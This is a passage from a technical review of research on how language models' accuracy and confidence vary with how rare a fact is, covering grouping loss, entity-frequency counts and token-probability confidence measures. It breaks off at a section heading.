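Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models on Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to human accuracy gave more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. (The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion, or 10^15, as an example, which is a thousand times smaller.)

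That forecast is now mainly of historical interest. It assumed that training data and methods would stay as they were for BLOOM, and a small change in the slope of such a line moves its endpoint by orders of magnitude. A more recent attempt by Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, produced a far smaller number, though for a different task. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service, co-founded by the lead author, to check whether the references were real and correct. For 16 models with known sizes, the following formula explained 60% of the variation in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1:

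quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a public catalogue, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. According to the fit, making a model ten times larger helps as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many publications.

The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Changing the first coefficient by up to one standard error in either direction, with the others fixed, gives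 estimates from 18 to 65 trillion.

The contrast between these two topics also overstates how much DeepSeek V4 Pro depended on frequency. Across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between the number of works and the quality of its references was 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute the low correlation to most of its references being correct whatever the topic. The models also chose which references to give, so they could give the ones they recalled best.

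### Rare facts in current models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the leading models have learned many rare facts but can't always produce them when asked. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model usually gave the right answer to each of four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

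GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. The difference in recall was much larger. When it had to answer immediately, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting it reason first raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

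A calibrated model would therefore need a confidence that follows its chance of recalling the fact under the question as worded. A sign that the fact is stored somewhere in the network would be too optimistic, especially for rare facts. (These are models trained well beyond the base stage, and the study did not measure their confidence.)

These results do not rule out large gaps in models' knowledge of rare facts, because even the least-viewed fifth of this sample consists of facts that appear in Wikipedia. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) examined 791,060 long-tail facts in Arabic and English and found that five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters lacked 67 to 93% of them, depending on the model and language. For any two models from different families, 75 to 91% of the facts missing from at least one were missing from both. Reasoning helped little, as at least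 98.8% of the reasoning tokens that each model generated on missing facts came before a wrong answer.

The two studies tested models of different sizes on different facts, but their results on reasoning are consistent. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of those it had not encoded. Reasoning thus helps with rare facts that a model has learned, and the models probably never learned most of the 791,060 facts.

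### Frequent people with rare names

The number of documents about a fact is the same whatever name a question uses for its subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether the name affects a model's answer by asking about the same fact under different names. They took the names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the right article. Pythia-12B, a base model trained on the Pile, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

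In a preliminary test with PopQA, replacing the usual name in a question with an alternative one changed whether Pythia-12B was right in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs of questions, mostly from right to wrong. Of the questions it answered correctly with the usual name, the published counts imply that it got about 40% wrong with the alternative. In the main tests of 13 models, changes in spelling or punctuation did less harm than pseudonyms and abbreviations.

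For the models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues then separated two counts. Entity frequency is the number of times any name for the subject appears in the corpus, and name frequency is the number of times the particular name in the question appears. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of each count for Pythia-12B. The last two columns give partial correlations, which control for the other count.

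| Name in the question | Entity frequency | Name frequency | Entity frequency, controlling for name | Name frequency, controlling for entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia title | 0.244 | 0.197 | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Alternative name | 0.196 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| Both together | 0.218 | 0.183 | 0.142 | 0.074 |

When the question used the usual name, the frequency of that name did not improve predictions of accuracy beyond what entity frequency provided. When it used an alternative name, both frequencies helped to predict accuracy. Pythia-12B evidently carries over some, but not all, of what it learned about a person from one name to another. When the researchers asked the model directly whether two names belonged to the same entity, its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing.

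All these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.218 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy between questions. One reason is that both counts concern only the subject, whereas Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that also mention the answer. Another is that individual answers are mostly either right or wrong, which leaves much variation that no count could explain. Much stronger correlations in other studies often come from averaging over many questions before calculating the correlation.

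The analysis also leaves out the rarest names. It includes a name only if the linker found that exact name in the corpus at least once, which was true for only 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name.

A question can be rare in a way that a count of documents about the fact would miss, for example when it refers to a person by an obscure pseudonym. If a model's confidence depended only on how well it had learned facts about the person, it would be too high on such a question. If the unfamiliar name lowered its confidence, the model could still be well calibrated. Nishida and colleagues did not measure confidence, so either is possible.

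### Errors in the counts

Counting pairs of entities is still better than counting subjects or answers alone. The accuracy results of Kandpal and colleagues support this, as do measurements of models' internal representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how close OLMo models came to representing relations, such as that between a company and its headquarters, in linear form. This measure correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together, but only at 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with answer frequency.

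The document counts can be too low, because the entity linker misses indirect mentions, or too high, because two entities can appear together by chance. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) includes aliases in its search and requires both entities to appear in the same sentence. This removes many chance pairings but misses facts stated across two sentences, and it still counts sentences that name both entities without stating the right relation.

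Overcounting is probably the greater problem for rare facts. Suppose that a third of the counted documents for every question state the answer, as in the sample Kandpal and colleagues checked, and that documents are independent. A question with 100 counted documents then almost certainly has at least one that states the answer. With three counted documents, there is a 30% chance that none does, in which case the model could only have guessed. The actual share presumably varies a lot between questions.

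The rule for choosing the question's entity also raises the counts. One TriviaQA question asks which New York building a certain architect designed, and the answer is the Chrysler Building. If the linker recognizes both the architect and New York, the rule will probably choose New York, because the city must appear with the building in far more documents than the architect does. The count then has little to do with how many documents say who designed the building.

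A count of zero is more informative. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that checks a model's sentences against a training corpus as the model writes, and looks up sources whenever two entities in a claim never appear together in the corpus. According to the paper, this absence is a strong sign that the model made the claim up, although finding the entities together does not make a claim true. Kandpal and colleagues dropped facts with a count of zero as probable linking errors.

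Such errors would matter just as much in a study of calibration. Suppose a model is 20 points overconfident on rare facts and 5 points underconfident on common ones, and 30% of the questions in the "rare" group are really about common facts whose aliases the linker missed. The group's measured overconfidence would be 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 = 12.5 points. The study would correctly find that the model is overconfident on rare facts, but it would understate that overconfidence by more than a third.

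### Measures of confidence in related studies

No published study seems to plot both confidence and accuracy on factual questions against document counts in an open corpus, for base models or any others, though a less well-known one may exist. Several studies include part of what such a comparison needs.

Head-to-Tail, a benchmark by Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), groups entities by popularity, measured for example by votes or the number of known facts, and lets models answer "unsure". The most popular entities, which together account for the first third of all popularity, form the head. Those that account for the next third form the torso, and the rest form the tail. For films and other titles on IMDb, the head has 767 entries and the tail has 7.5 million.

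GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40.3% in the head to 33.4% in the torso and 19.0% in the tail. It attempted 64% of the head questions and got 63% of those right, and it attempted 35% of the tail questions and got 54% of those right. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, attempted about 45% of the questions in both groups, but the share of those it got right fell from 35% to 14%. Both models are old, and the choice between answering and "unsure" is a very crude measure of confidence. Still, the results show that two models can both become less accurate in the tail while only one of them answers "unsure" noticeably more often.

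*ComparisonQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) controlled for difficulty by asking models the same multiple-choice question about a common and a rare entity of the same type. The accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 8B, with examples in the prompt, fell from 75.6% for common entities to 61.0% for rare ones. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, rose from 21.9 to 23.8. The model was thus less sure about rare entities, but perplexity is not a probability of being right, so the difference between it and accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Unusual names also raise perplexity, even when the model knows the answer. *ComparisonQA* measured an entity's frequency by its number of relationships in a database, not by counting documents.

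*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) comes closest to relating calibration to how often something appears in a corpus. It tested whether models' probabilities matched the odds implied by numbers in the prompt, and looked up how often those numbers appear in Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Base models were less well calibrated when one number was much more frequent in Dolma than the other, while instruction-tuned models were better calibrated. But the prompt contained everything needed for the answer, so the result may not apply to facts that models must recall from training.

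*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, relates their accuracy on factual questions to how often the entities in the questions had appeared in the text each saved version of a model had seen. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) separately measures the calibration of the same model family across model sizes and stages of pretraining. Combining the two analyses would require recording the models' confidence on the factual questions and sorting it by the existing entity counts.

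Newer base models would also be suitable. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) measured confidence as the total probability of all wordings of the top answer, using versions of Olmo 3 and Marin 8B saved during pretraining. They looked especially at questions that one version answered correctly and another did not. The question stays the same while the model's knowledge changes, so the topic's obscurity can't explain any difference in confidence.

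Confidence separated right from wrong answers less well on questions whose outcome changed during training. For Marin 8B on Jeopardy quiz-show questions, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 89% over the full set and 76% on the questions whose outcome changed. Part of the 76% may come from a general rise in confidence during training. On trivia questions whose outcome changed, simply assigning higher confidence to answers from later versions of Marin reached 78%. This suggests that confidence tracks how hard a question seems in general better than it tracks whether the model has learned the particular fact.

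The test sets of 5,000 questions may contain too few rare facts to group by document count. Kandpal and colleagues used far more of TriviaQA and plotted only groups with at least 500 questions. With 500 questions, the standard error of accuracy is at most about 2 points, so overconfidence of 10 points would be detectable even on facts that appear in only a handful of documents.

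## Birth dates of famous and obscure people

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) asked two instruction-tuned models when people were born and compared confidence with accuracy separately for famous and obscure people. It measured popularity instead of counting documents. Overall, Mistral 7B's confidence was close to its accuracy on a test set of about 5,000 people. The gap between the two was larger for obscure people than for famous ones, and it was very large for people from India and China.

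### Questions and measures of confidence

The questions came from YAGO, a public database of facts. There were about 10,000 questions on each of three relations: the birth year of a person, the founder of a business and the composer of a piece of music. The birth-year questions differed only in the name. Chen and colleagues measured popularity by backlinks, the number of other pages that link to the subject's page. They kept half the questions for testing and used the rest to fit corrections.

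The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and measured confidence in two ways. In the first, the model stated a probability along with its guess. The second used SelfCheckGPT, in which the model gives a main answer and then answers the same question several more times. A smaller model trained to compare texts estimates the probability that each further answer contradicts the main one, and confidence is one minus the average of these probabilities. If seven out of ten further answers give the same year as the main answer, confidence is about 70%.

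The smaller model has to choose between agreement and contradiction, even if an answer is too vague for either. If a model keeps replying that it doesn't know an obscure person, its replies agree with each other, so it could get high confidence for an answer that counts as wrong.

### Curves for popularity and nationality

Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for Mistral's repeated answers about birth years. The curve for everyone combined lay near the diagonal. When they split the people by backlinks, the curves for popular people were generally closer to it than those for obscure people.

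They also combined the three relations and divided the subjects into eight equal groups by popularity. At the same confidence, answers about popular subjects tended to be right more often than average, and answers about obscure subjects less often. The models were therefore more overconfident about obscure subjects. They were not necessarily underconfident about popular ones, because they were overconfident on average. For example, Mistral's confidence was around 50% where about 20% of its answers were right.

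Combining the relations could distort this comparison, because Mistral was right about 25% of the composers but only 7% of the birth years. A popularity group with more songs would look better for that reason alone. The separate curves for birth years don't have this problem.

The researchers also compared people by nationality, using the United States, Germany, France, India and China. They judged Mistral's calibration satisfactory for Americans and French people and dismal for almost all Indian and Chinese people, but did not quantify either error. Mistral was probably overconfident about Indian and Chinese people, since both it and Llama 2 were less accurate about them than about Americans and French people, and Llama 2 was overconfident about all five nationalities.

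These curves are based on few correct answers. At 7% accuracy, Mistral gave the right birth year for about 360 of the 5,000 people. If a confidence bin holds 20 people of one nationality and half the answers are correct, the standard error of the bin's accuracy is 11 points. The estimates for the eight popularity groups are more precise because they use all three relations. With the 15 bins that Chen and colleagues used, each bin in a group holds about 120 answers on average, and a bin of that size has a standard error of at most 5 points.

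### Equal agreement, unequal accuracy

A confidence measure can be equally good at separating right from wrong answers in two groups and still be miscalibrated on both. Suppose that repeated answers mostly agree for 80% of a model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, whoever the question is about. If the model knows the birth years of 30% of famous people, agreement means that the answer is right 77% of the time:

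(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

If the model knows the birth years of only 3% of obscure people, the same calculation gives 20%. Most of the agreement then comes from wrong answers, because there are so many of them. To be calibrated on both groups, the model would have to base its confidence partly on how likely it was to know the person.

This is another form of the hard-easy effect. It could explain the results for both popularity and nationality even if estimating confidence is no harder for obscure people than for famous ones.

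### Splitting the Brier score into three losses

Grouping loss is a way to measure these differences with one number. It is part of the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a decomposition that Kull and Flach published in 2015. For answers that are either right or wrong, it becomes

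E[(s − y)²] = E[(s − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

E is the average over all questions, s is the confidence in an answer, and y is the outcome. The accuracy of all answers with confidence s is c, and q is the true chance that a particular answer is right. *Uncertainty in the LLM era* (Varoquaux, 2025) describes calibration loss as a measure of bias and grouping loss as a measure of variance.

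In the earlier example, a model is 70% confident in every answer but right on 75% of common questions and 50% of rare ones. Its calibration loss is zero. Its grouping loss is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010

The irreducible loss is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, and adding the grouping loss of 0.010 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Rare questions make up a fifth of the test but contribute 0.008 of the grouping loss, because the errors are squared.

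This calculation assumes that all the questions within a group have the same chance of a right answer. Researchers don't know q, so they have to estimate grouping loss from differences between groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that such an estimate misses any loss from variation within the groups. If half of the rare questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and the other half 10%, the true grouping loss is 0.042, and splitting the questions by popularity reveals less than a quarter of it.

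Confidence bins cause an error in the opposite direction. A wide bin combines answers with different confidence levels, so their accuracy would vary even without grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate this extra variation and subtract it.

### Results for people, businesses and songs

Mistral's stated confidence had Brier scores of 150 on birth years and 161 on founders. Chen and colleagues multiplied their losses by 100, so these scores would be impossible if the Brier score were the squared error for a single outcome. The definition in *Beyond calibration* explains them, because it adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, which here are "right" and "wrong". These two errors are equal, so the score doubles and its maximum becomes 200.

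The accuracy figures support this reading. Mistral was right about 6.2% of birth years when it stated its confidence. A constant confidence of 6.2% would score 5.8 on a scale up to 100 and 11.6 on a scale up to 200. After an ordinary recalibration, Mistral scored 11.1, which is close to the second figure. Dividing the published figures by 200 therefore makes them comparable with the losses in the example above.

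The table gives the results for confidence from repeated answers, on the scale up to 200. The fifth column, calculated from the accuracy, gives the Brier score a model would get if it always reported its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Question | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Birth year | 7.2% | 11.4 | 13.4 | 1.34 | 0.21 |
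| Mistral 7B | Founder | 9.4% | 21.7 | 17.0 | 9.65 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | Composer | 25.3% | 24.2 | 37.8 | 3.84 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | Birth year | 15.9% | 54.1 | 26.7 | 33.56 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | Founder | 19.9% | 50.0 | 31.9 | 26.47 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | Composer | 36.1% | 58.7 | 46.1 | 25.56 | 4.67 |

Mistral's good overall curve for birth years was the exception. Dividing a loss by 200 and taking the square root gives the typical size of the error. For calibration on birth years, the typical error is 8 percentage points for Mistral, which is noticeable when only 7% of answers are right, and 41 points for Llama 2. Llama 2 would have scored better on all three relations by giving the same confidence for every answer.

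Stated confidence was even more poorly calibrated. Mistral's calibration loss of 139 on birth years corresponds to an error of 83 points, so users who asked Mistral for its confidence would have seen very high values for answers that were nearly all wrong.

Grouping loss was largest for questions about composers, reaching 9.55 for Mistral's stated confidence. This means that among answers with the same confidence, the chance of being right typically differed from the average by at least 22 percentage points. Mistral and Llama 2 answered more questions correctly about composers than about birth years or founders, which leaves more room for the chance of being right to vary between questions.

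### How a grouping loss of 0.21 can hide large errors

Mistral's grouping loss of 0.21 for birth years corresponds to a typical deviation of only 3 points, but this is compatible with dismal calibration for two nationalities because the deviation is an average over all the answers. At 7% accuracy, most answers probably had low confidence and almost no chance of being right, so groups could differ only slightly among them. If the groups differed as much as in the 70% example, but only among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, the grouping loss would be 0.1 × 0.010 = 0.001, or 0.20 on the published scale.

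A large error in a small group would have the same effect. If 1% of answers were 32 points less accurate than others with the same confidence, the grouping loss would again be about 0.20.

The estimated grouping loss of 0.21 is also uncertain. It fell to 0.01 after an ordinary recalibration, which adjusts each answer's confidence using only the confidence itself. Recalibration cannot lower the true grouping loss, because answers that had the same confidence before still share one afterwards, and their true chances of being correct vary as much as they did. It can only raise the loss, by giving the same confidence to answers that previously had different ones. The fall must therefore come from error in the estimates, and 0.21 may not be distinguishable from zero. The estimate of 9.55 for composers is more credible because it was still 9.13 after recalibration.

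### Calibrating groups separately

To reduce grouping loss, Chen and colleagues calibrated different types of questions separately. They sorted the questions into eight groups with a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The tests used the hidden states of the language model's top layer, which are the numbers that layer computes as it processes a question. They trained the tree to form groups in which the model's confidence tended to be wrong in a similar way. For each group, they then fitted a separate curve from confidence to accuracy using isotonic regression, which requires only that the curve never goes down.

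In all 12 combinations of model, confidence measure and relation, this gave a lower Brier score than a single curve for all questions. For birth years and founders, the improvement was at most 1.6 points on the 200-point scale, and only 0.04 for Mistral's repeated answers about birth years. Most of the benefit came from the single curve, which reduced the score for Mistral's stated confidence on birth years from 150 to 11.

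The separate curves helped more with composers. For Mistral's stated confidence, they lowered the Brier score from 34.1 to 26.6 and the grouping loss from 9.13 to 0.89. The stated confidence evidently did not reflect all the information in the hidden states about which answers were likely to be right. In a test with the larger Llama 13B, two groups produced most of the improvement, and more than eight added little.

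Chen and colleagues' method does not specifically target popularity or nationality, since the tree forms its own groups, so they checked whether it also improved calibration for those groups. With a single curve, Llama 2 was still miscalibrated in the popularity groups when its confidence was above 60%. With separate curves, the results for all four popularity groups moved closer to the diagonal. The curves for the five nationalities also improved but remained imperfect.

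The method did less well on other questions. With Llama 13B, it slightly improved the Brier score on TriviaQA and a set of science questions, but made it 2 to 3 points worse than a single curve on TruthfulQA and a set of medical questions with longer answers. None of these sets had more than 1,000 questions, which is little data for fitting eight curves.

A more direct approach is to specify the groups in advance. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied individual claims in biographies written by language models. Standard methods gave good calibration over the whole dataset but not within demographic groups, such as biographies of women. Multicalibration methods, which used the group information, improved calibration within the groups and preserved it overall. These methods require knowing which groups matter and having labels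 for them, whereas a decision tree can also be applied to questions about people who are not in any database.

### Nationality, names and later training

Nationality is only loosely related to how often a person appears in training text. A famous Chinese politician may appear far more often than an obscure French painter. Comparing people from different countries with similar numbers of backlinks would help to distinguish the effect of nationality from that of frequency, but Chen and colleagues examined popularity and nationality one at a time.

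Ambiguous names may explain part of the difference. Many Chinese people share a name when it is written in the Latin alphabet, and the question identified the person only by name. A model could give the correct birth year of one Wang Wei and be marked wrong because the database entry was about another. If it gave the same year each time it was asked, it would look overconfident.

The models' later training also limits what we can conclude about base models from these results. Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference training damaged the calibration of another version of Mistral 7B, so later training may have caused much of the overconfidence here. It is a less obvious explanation for the difference between famous and obscure people. Testing the base version of Mistral on the same birth years would show whether that difference existed before the later training.

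*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) develops better estimators and also finds substantial grouping loss in language models' answers. It reports that this loss decreases with model size and instruction tuning. If so, newer and larger models should have less grouping loss than the two tested on birth years, while base models could have more.

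### Sparse regions in image classification

Image classifiers have a similar problem with unusual images. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, tested 504 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared each network's internal representations of images, and counted an image as more unusual the greater its average distance from its ten nearest neighbours in a separate set.

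The researchers then matched images from the sparsest and densest fifths so that the classifier's confidence was about the same for both. Classifiers were correct more often on images from dense regions, and the difference was statistically significant for over 80% of them, or 72% after a correction for multiple tests. Because confidence was matched, lower accuracy in sparse regions means greater overconfidence there. More accurate classifiers tended to show a larger difference.

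Temperature scaling, a common correction that adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with one parameter, barely reduced the difference. Xiong and colleagues also tested a language model trained to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.5 points, but the error was 2.2 points when they calculated it separately for texts in sparse and dense regions. Some of the increase comes from the greater sampling noise in smaller bins. Adding a correction based on how unusual each text was reduced this error from 2.2 to 1.3 points.

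Overfitting is a possible cause. In one comparison, the classifiers were 32 points more accurate on training images than on new ones in sparse regions, but only 0.6 points more accurate in dense regions. A classifier can memorize an unusual training image and become confident about others that look a little like it. This explanation may not apply to base language models, whose developers usually stop training before the loss on new text rises. Also, a question about someone who rarely appears in the training text may not itself be unusual, since a question about an obscure person's birth year differs from one about Einstein's only in the name.

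## Questions about films, songs and basketball players

Instruction-tuned models are also more overconfident about less popular subjects when asked who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B had an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 73% on films, compared with 80% and 39% on songs, and 60% and 13% on basketball players. Accuracy fell more than confidence, so overconfidence rose from 18 percentage points on films to 47 on basketball players.

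However, the researchers measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and this alone could produce much of the increase. They have since published a retitled revision (2026) that looks more closely at wrong answers and covers six models, all with training beyond the base stage.

### Three datasets and three measures of popularity

The questions come from a collection that Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) built from Wikidata for *Attention Satisfies*, a study of how models process factual questions. They measured popularity by sitelinks, which roughly count the language editions of Wikipedia that have a page about an entity. Michael Jordan has at least 90 sitelinks and the Finnish player Kimmo Muurinen has at most 10. They included only players with at least five sitelinks, partly to avoid extremely obscure knowledge. They asked for each player's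 year of birth, whereas Ni and colleagues asked for the birthplace.

Ni and colleagues used sitelinks to measure the popularity of both the subject and the correct answer. They also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention the two together, as a stand-in for the training documents that Kandpal and colleagues counted directly.

On average, the questions about films have the most popular subjects and those about basketball players have the least popular. The order is reversed for the correct answers, because a city usually has pages in more languages than a film director.

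Ni and colleagues dropped a question if any of their models gave no answer or named something not in Wikidata. For films and songs, they also dropped entities whose names appear in more than 6,000 documents, because a search for the band Queen, for example, finds many pages unrelated to it. These filters left 8,184 of 10,964 films and 13,136 of 13,309 players, but only 852 of 2,157 songs. The remaining songs probably underrepresent famous performers. Dropping answers missing from Wikidata also removes some invented names, which would otherwise have counted as errors.

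### Confidence and accuracy on each dataset

The first version tested the instruction-tuned models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. The models always generated the most likely next token. Ni and colleagues counted a response as right if it contained the correct answer.

They also reported a measure called alignment. For each question, it is one minus the difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Together with average accuracy a and average confidence c, average alignment m reveals how confident the model was when it was right:

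average confidence in right answers = (a + c + m − 1) / (2a)

The average for wrong answers then follows from the overall average. The last two columns of the table give the results. All figures are percentages, except overconfidence, which is in percentage points and was calculated before rounding.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
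|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Films | 73 | 91 | 18 | 96 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | Songs | 39 | 80 | 41 | 92 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | Basketball | 13 | 60 | 47 | 74 | 58 |
| Qwen2 7B | Films | 43 | 82 | 39 | 92 | 75 |
| Qwen2 7B | Songs | 26 | 78 | 52 | 91 | 74 |
| Qwen2 7B | Basketball | 10 | 75 | 65 | 86 | 74 |
| ChatGPT | Films | 95 | 99 | 4 | 99 | 88 |
| ChatGPT | Songs | 73 | 95 | 21 | 98 | 87 |
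| ChatGPT | Basketball | 35 | 79 | 44 | 92 | 72 |

All three models look overconfident on every dataset, and most overconfident on basketball players. Most of the increase in Llama 3's overconfidence comes between films and songs, where its accuracy fell by 34 points and its confidence by only 11. Between songs and basketball players, accuracy and confidence fell by similar amounts.

Qwen2 was about as confident in its wrong answers about basketball players as in those about films. Its average confidence was lower for players mainly because it gave fewer right answers, so there was little sign that it adjusted its confidence for the less familiar subject. Llama 3 and ChatGPT were less confident in their wrong answers about players than in those about films.

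### How averaging token probabilities inflates confidence

An average of token probabilities can make a calibrated model look overconfident, as can the scores that Tan and colleagues used. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.2, their average is 0.6, but the probability of the whole answer is 0.2. If the model is right 20% of the time in such cases, it is calibrated, but the average makes it look overconfident by 40 percentage points.

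In an extreme example, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, looked at the probabilities that Llama 3 8B gave to the tokens of "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" as an answer to a question about Obama. The probabilities were near zero up to "Harry Potter" and rose almost to the maximum at "Philosopher's". The average token probability therefore tends to be higher for longer names, even when the answer makes no sense. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) likewise found that the later pieces of a word had higher average certainty than the first in five models.

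The inflation is greater when the model knows less. If an answer has T tokens and only one of them is uncertain, with probability p, then

average confidence = 1 − (1 − p)/T

inflation = (1 − p) × (1 − 1/T)

A perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy as Llama 3 on each dataset would have an average confidence of 86% on films, 69% on songs and 57% on basketball players if all its answers had two tokens and the second always followed from the first. Llama 3's average confidence was 91%, 80% and 60%. Averaging token probabilities could therefore make a calibrated model look almost as overconfident as Llama 3, with the apparent overconfidence growing as the subjects become less popular.

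This result depends on how many tokens the answers have and where the uncertainty lies, so it does not show that Llama 3 is calibrated. With two tokens per answer, a calibrated Qwen2 would have scored 71%, 63% and 55%, well below the 82%, 78% and 75% that the real Qwen2 scored. With four tokens, a calibrated Qwen2 would have scored slightly more than the real one, but a calibrated Llama 3 would have scored 78% on basketball players instead of 60%. Unless the two models' answers differ a lot in length, averaging probably cannot explain both models' results.

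Some errors are clearly overconfident, even though the confidence scores are averages over tokens. Llama 3 answered with 95% confidence that Coline Serreau directed *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté*, but the director was Claude Lelouch. If an answer has T tokens with an average probability of m, the probability of the whole answer is at least 1 − T(1 − m). So even if "Coline Serreau" takes five tokens, the model gave the full name a probability of at least 75%.

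Instruction tuning makes high-confidence errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on PopQA and TriviaQA. The base models were much better calibrated and made far fewer errors at a confidence of 95% or more. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a score of 95% on a three-token answer means a probability of 86% for the whole answer. The models are therefore overconfident in these errors under either measure.

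Only the direction of their result is reliable, because their tables contradict each other. One lists base Mistral 7B at 52.3% accuracy over both datasets, while another lists it at 28.5% on PopQA and 45.1% on TriviaQA. The direction matches what Nakkiran and colleagues found, so base models may well be less overconfident about films, songs and basketball players too.

The geometric mean reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. For probabilities of 1.0 and 0.2, it is 0.45, between the ordinary average of 0.6 and the product of 0.2. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) found that the geometric mean consistently gave better calibration than the ordinary average, though this was for summaries of computer code.

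*The First Token Knows* (2026) proposes measuring confidence from only the first token that carries part of the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 depending on how concentrated the probability is among the 100 most likely tokens. It leaves out the near-certain endings of names, but it is not a probability of being right, and confidence in a common first name may be weak evidence that the model knows the surname. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, removing the later pieces of words did not consistently help confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

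The simplest test would be to repeat the comparison using the product of the token probabilities. If the researchers kept the probability of each token, the models would not have to answer the questions again. The product depends on how an answer is worded, but the test would show how much of the gap between films and basketball players comes from averaging.

### Other differences between films, songs and players

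The datasets differ in many ways besides popularity. A film usually has one or two directors, and its page normally names them at the start. A player's birthplace may be a minor detail even on a long page about a famous player. A model can therefore answer other questions about two players equally well but give the correct birthplace for only one of them.

The marking also works differently for places. If Wikidata records that a player was born in Brooklyn, the answer "New York" counts as wrong, although many readers would accept it. A model that could have named Brooklyn but answered "New York" would look overconfident. Huang and colleagues had people check 500 confident errors on other factual questions and found only three disputes of this kind. But most of their questions were not about birthplaces, so the problem could be more common in questions about basketball players.

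The number of tokens may vary too. A director's full name is usually longer than the name of a city, so at the same level of uncertainty, averaging would inflate confidence more on films, and the apparent increase in overconfidence from films to players would be smaller than the real one. Within each dataset, however, obscure names tend to split into more tokens than familiar ones, which would have the opposite effect.

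Finally, accuracy differs greatly between the datasets. The hard-easy effect would make models more overconfident on the basketball questions no matter why those questions are hard.

### Popular and obscure subjects within each dataset

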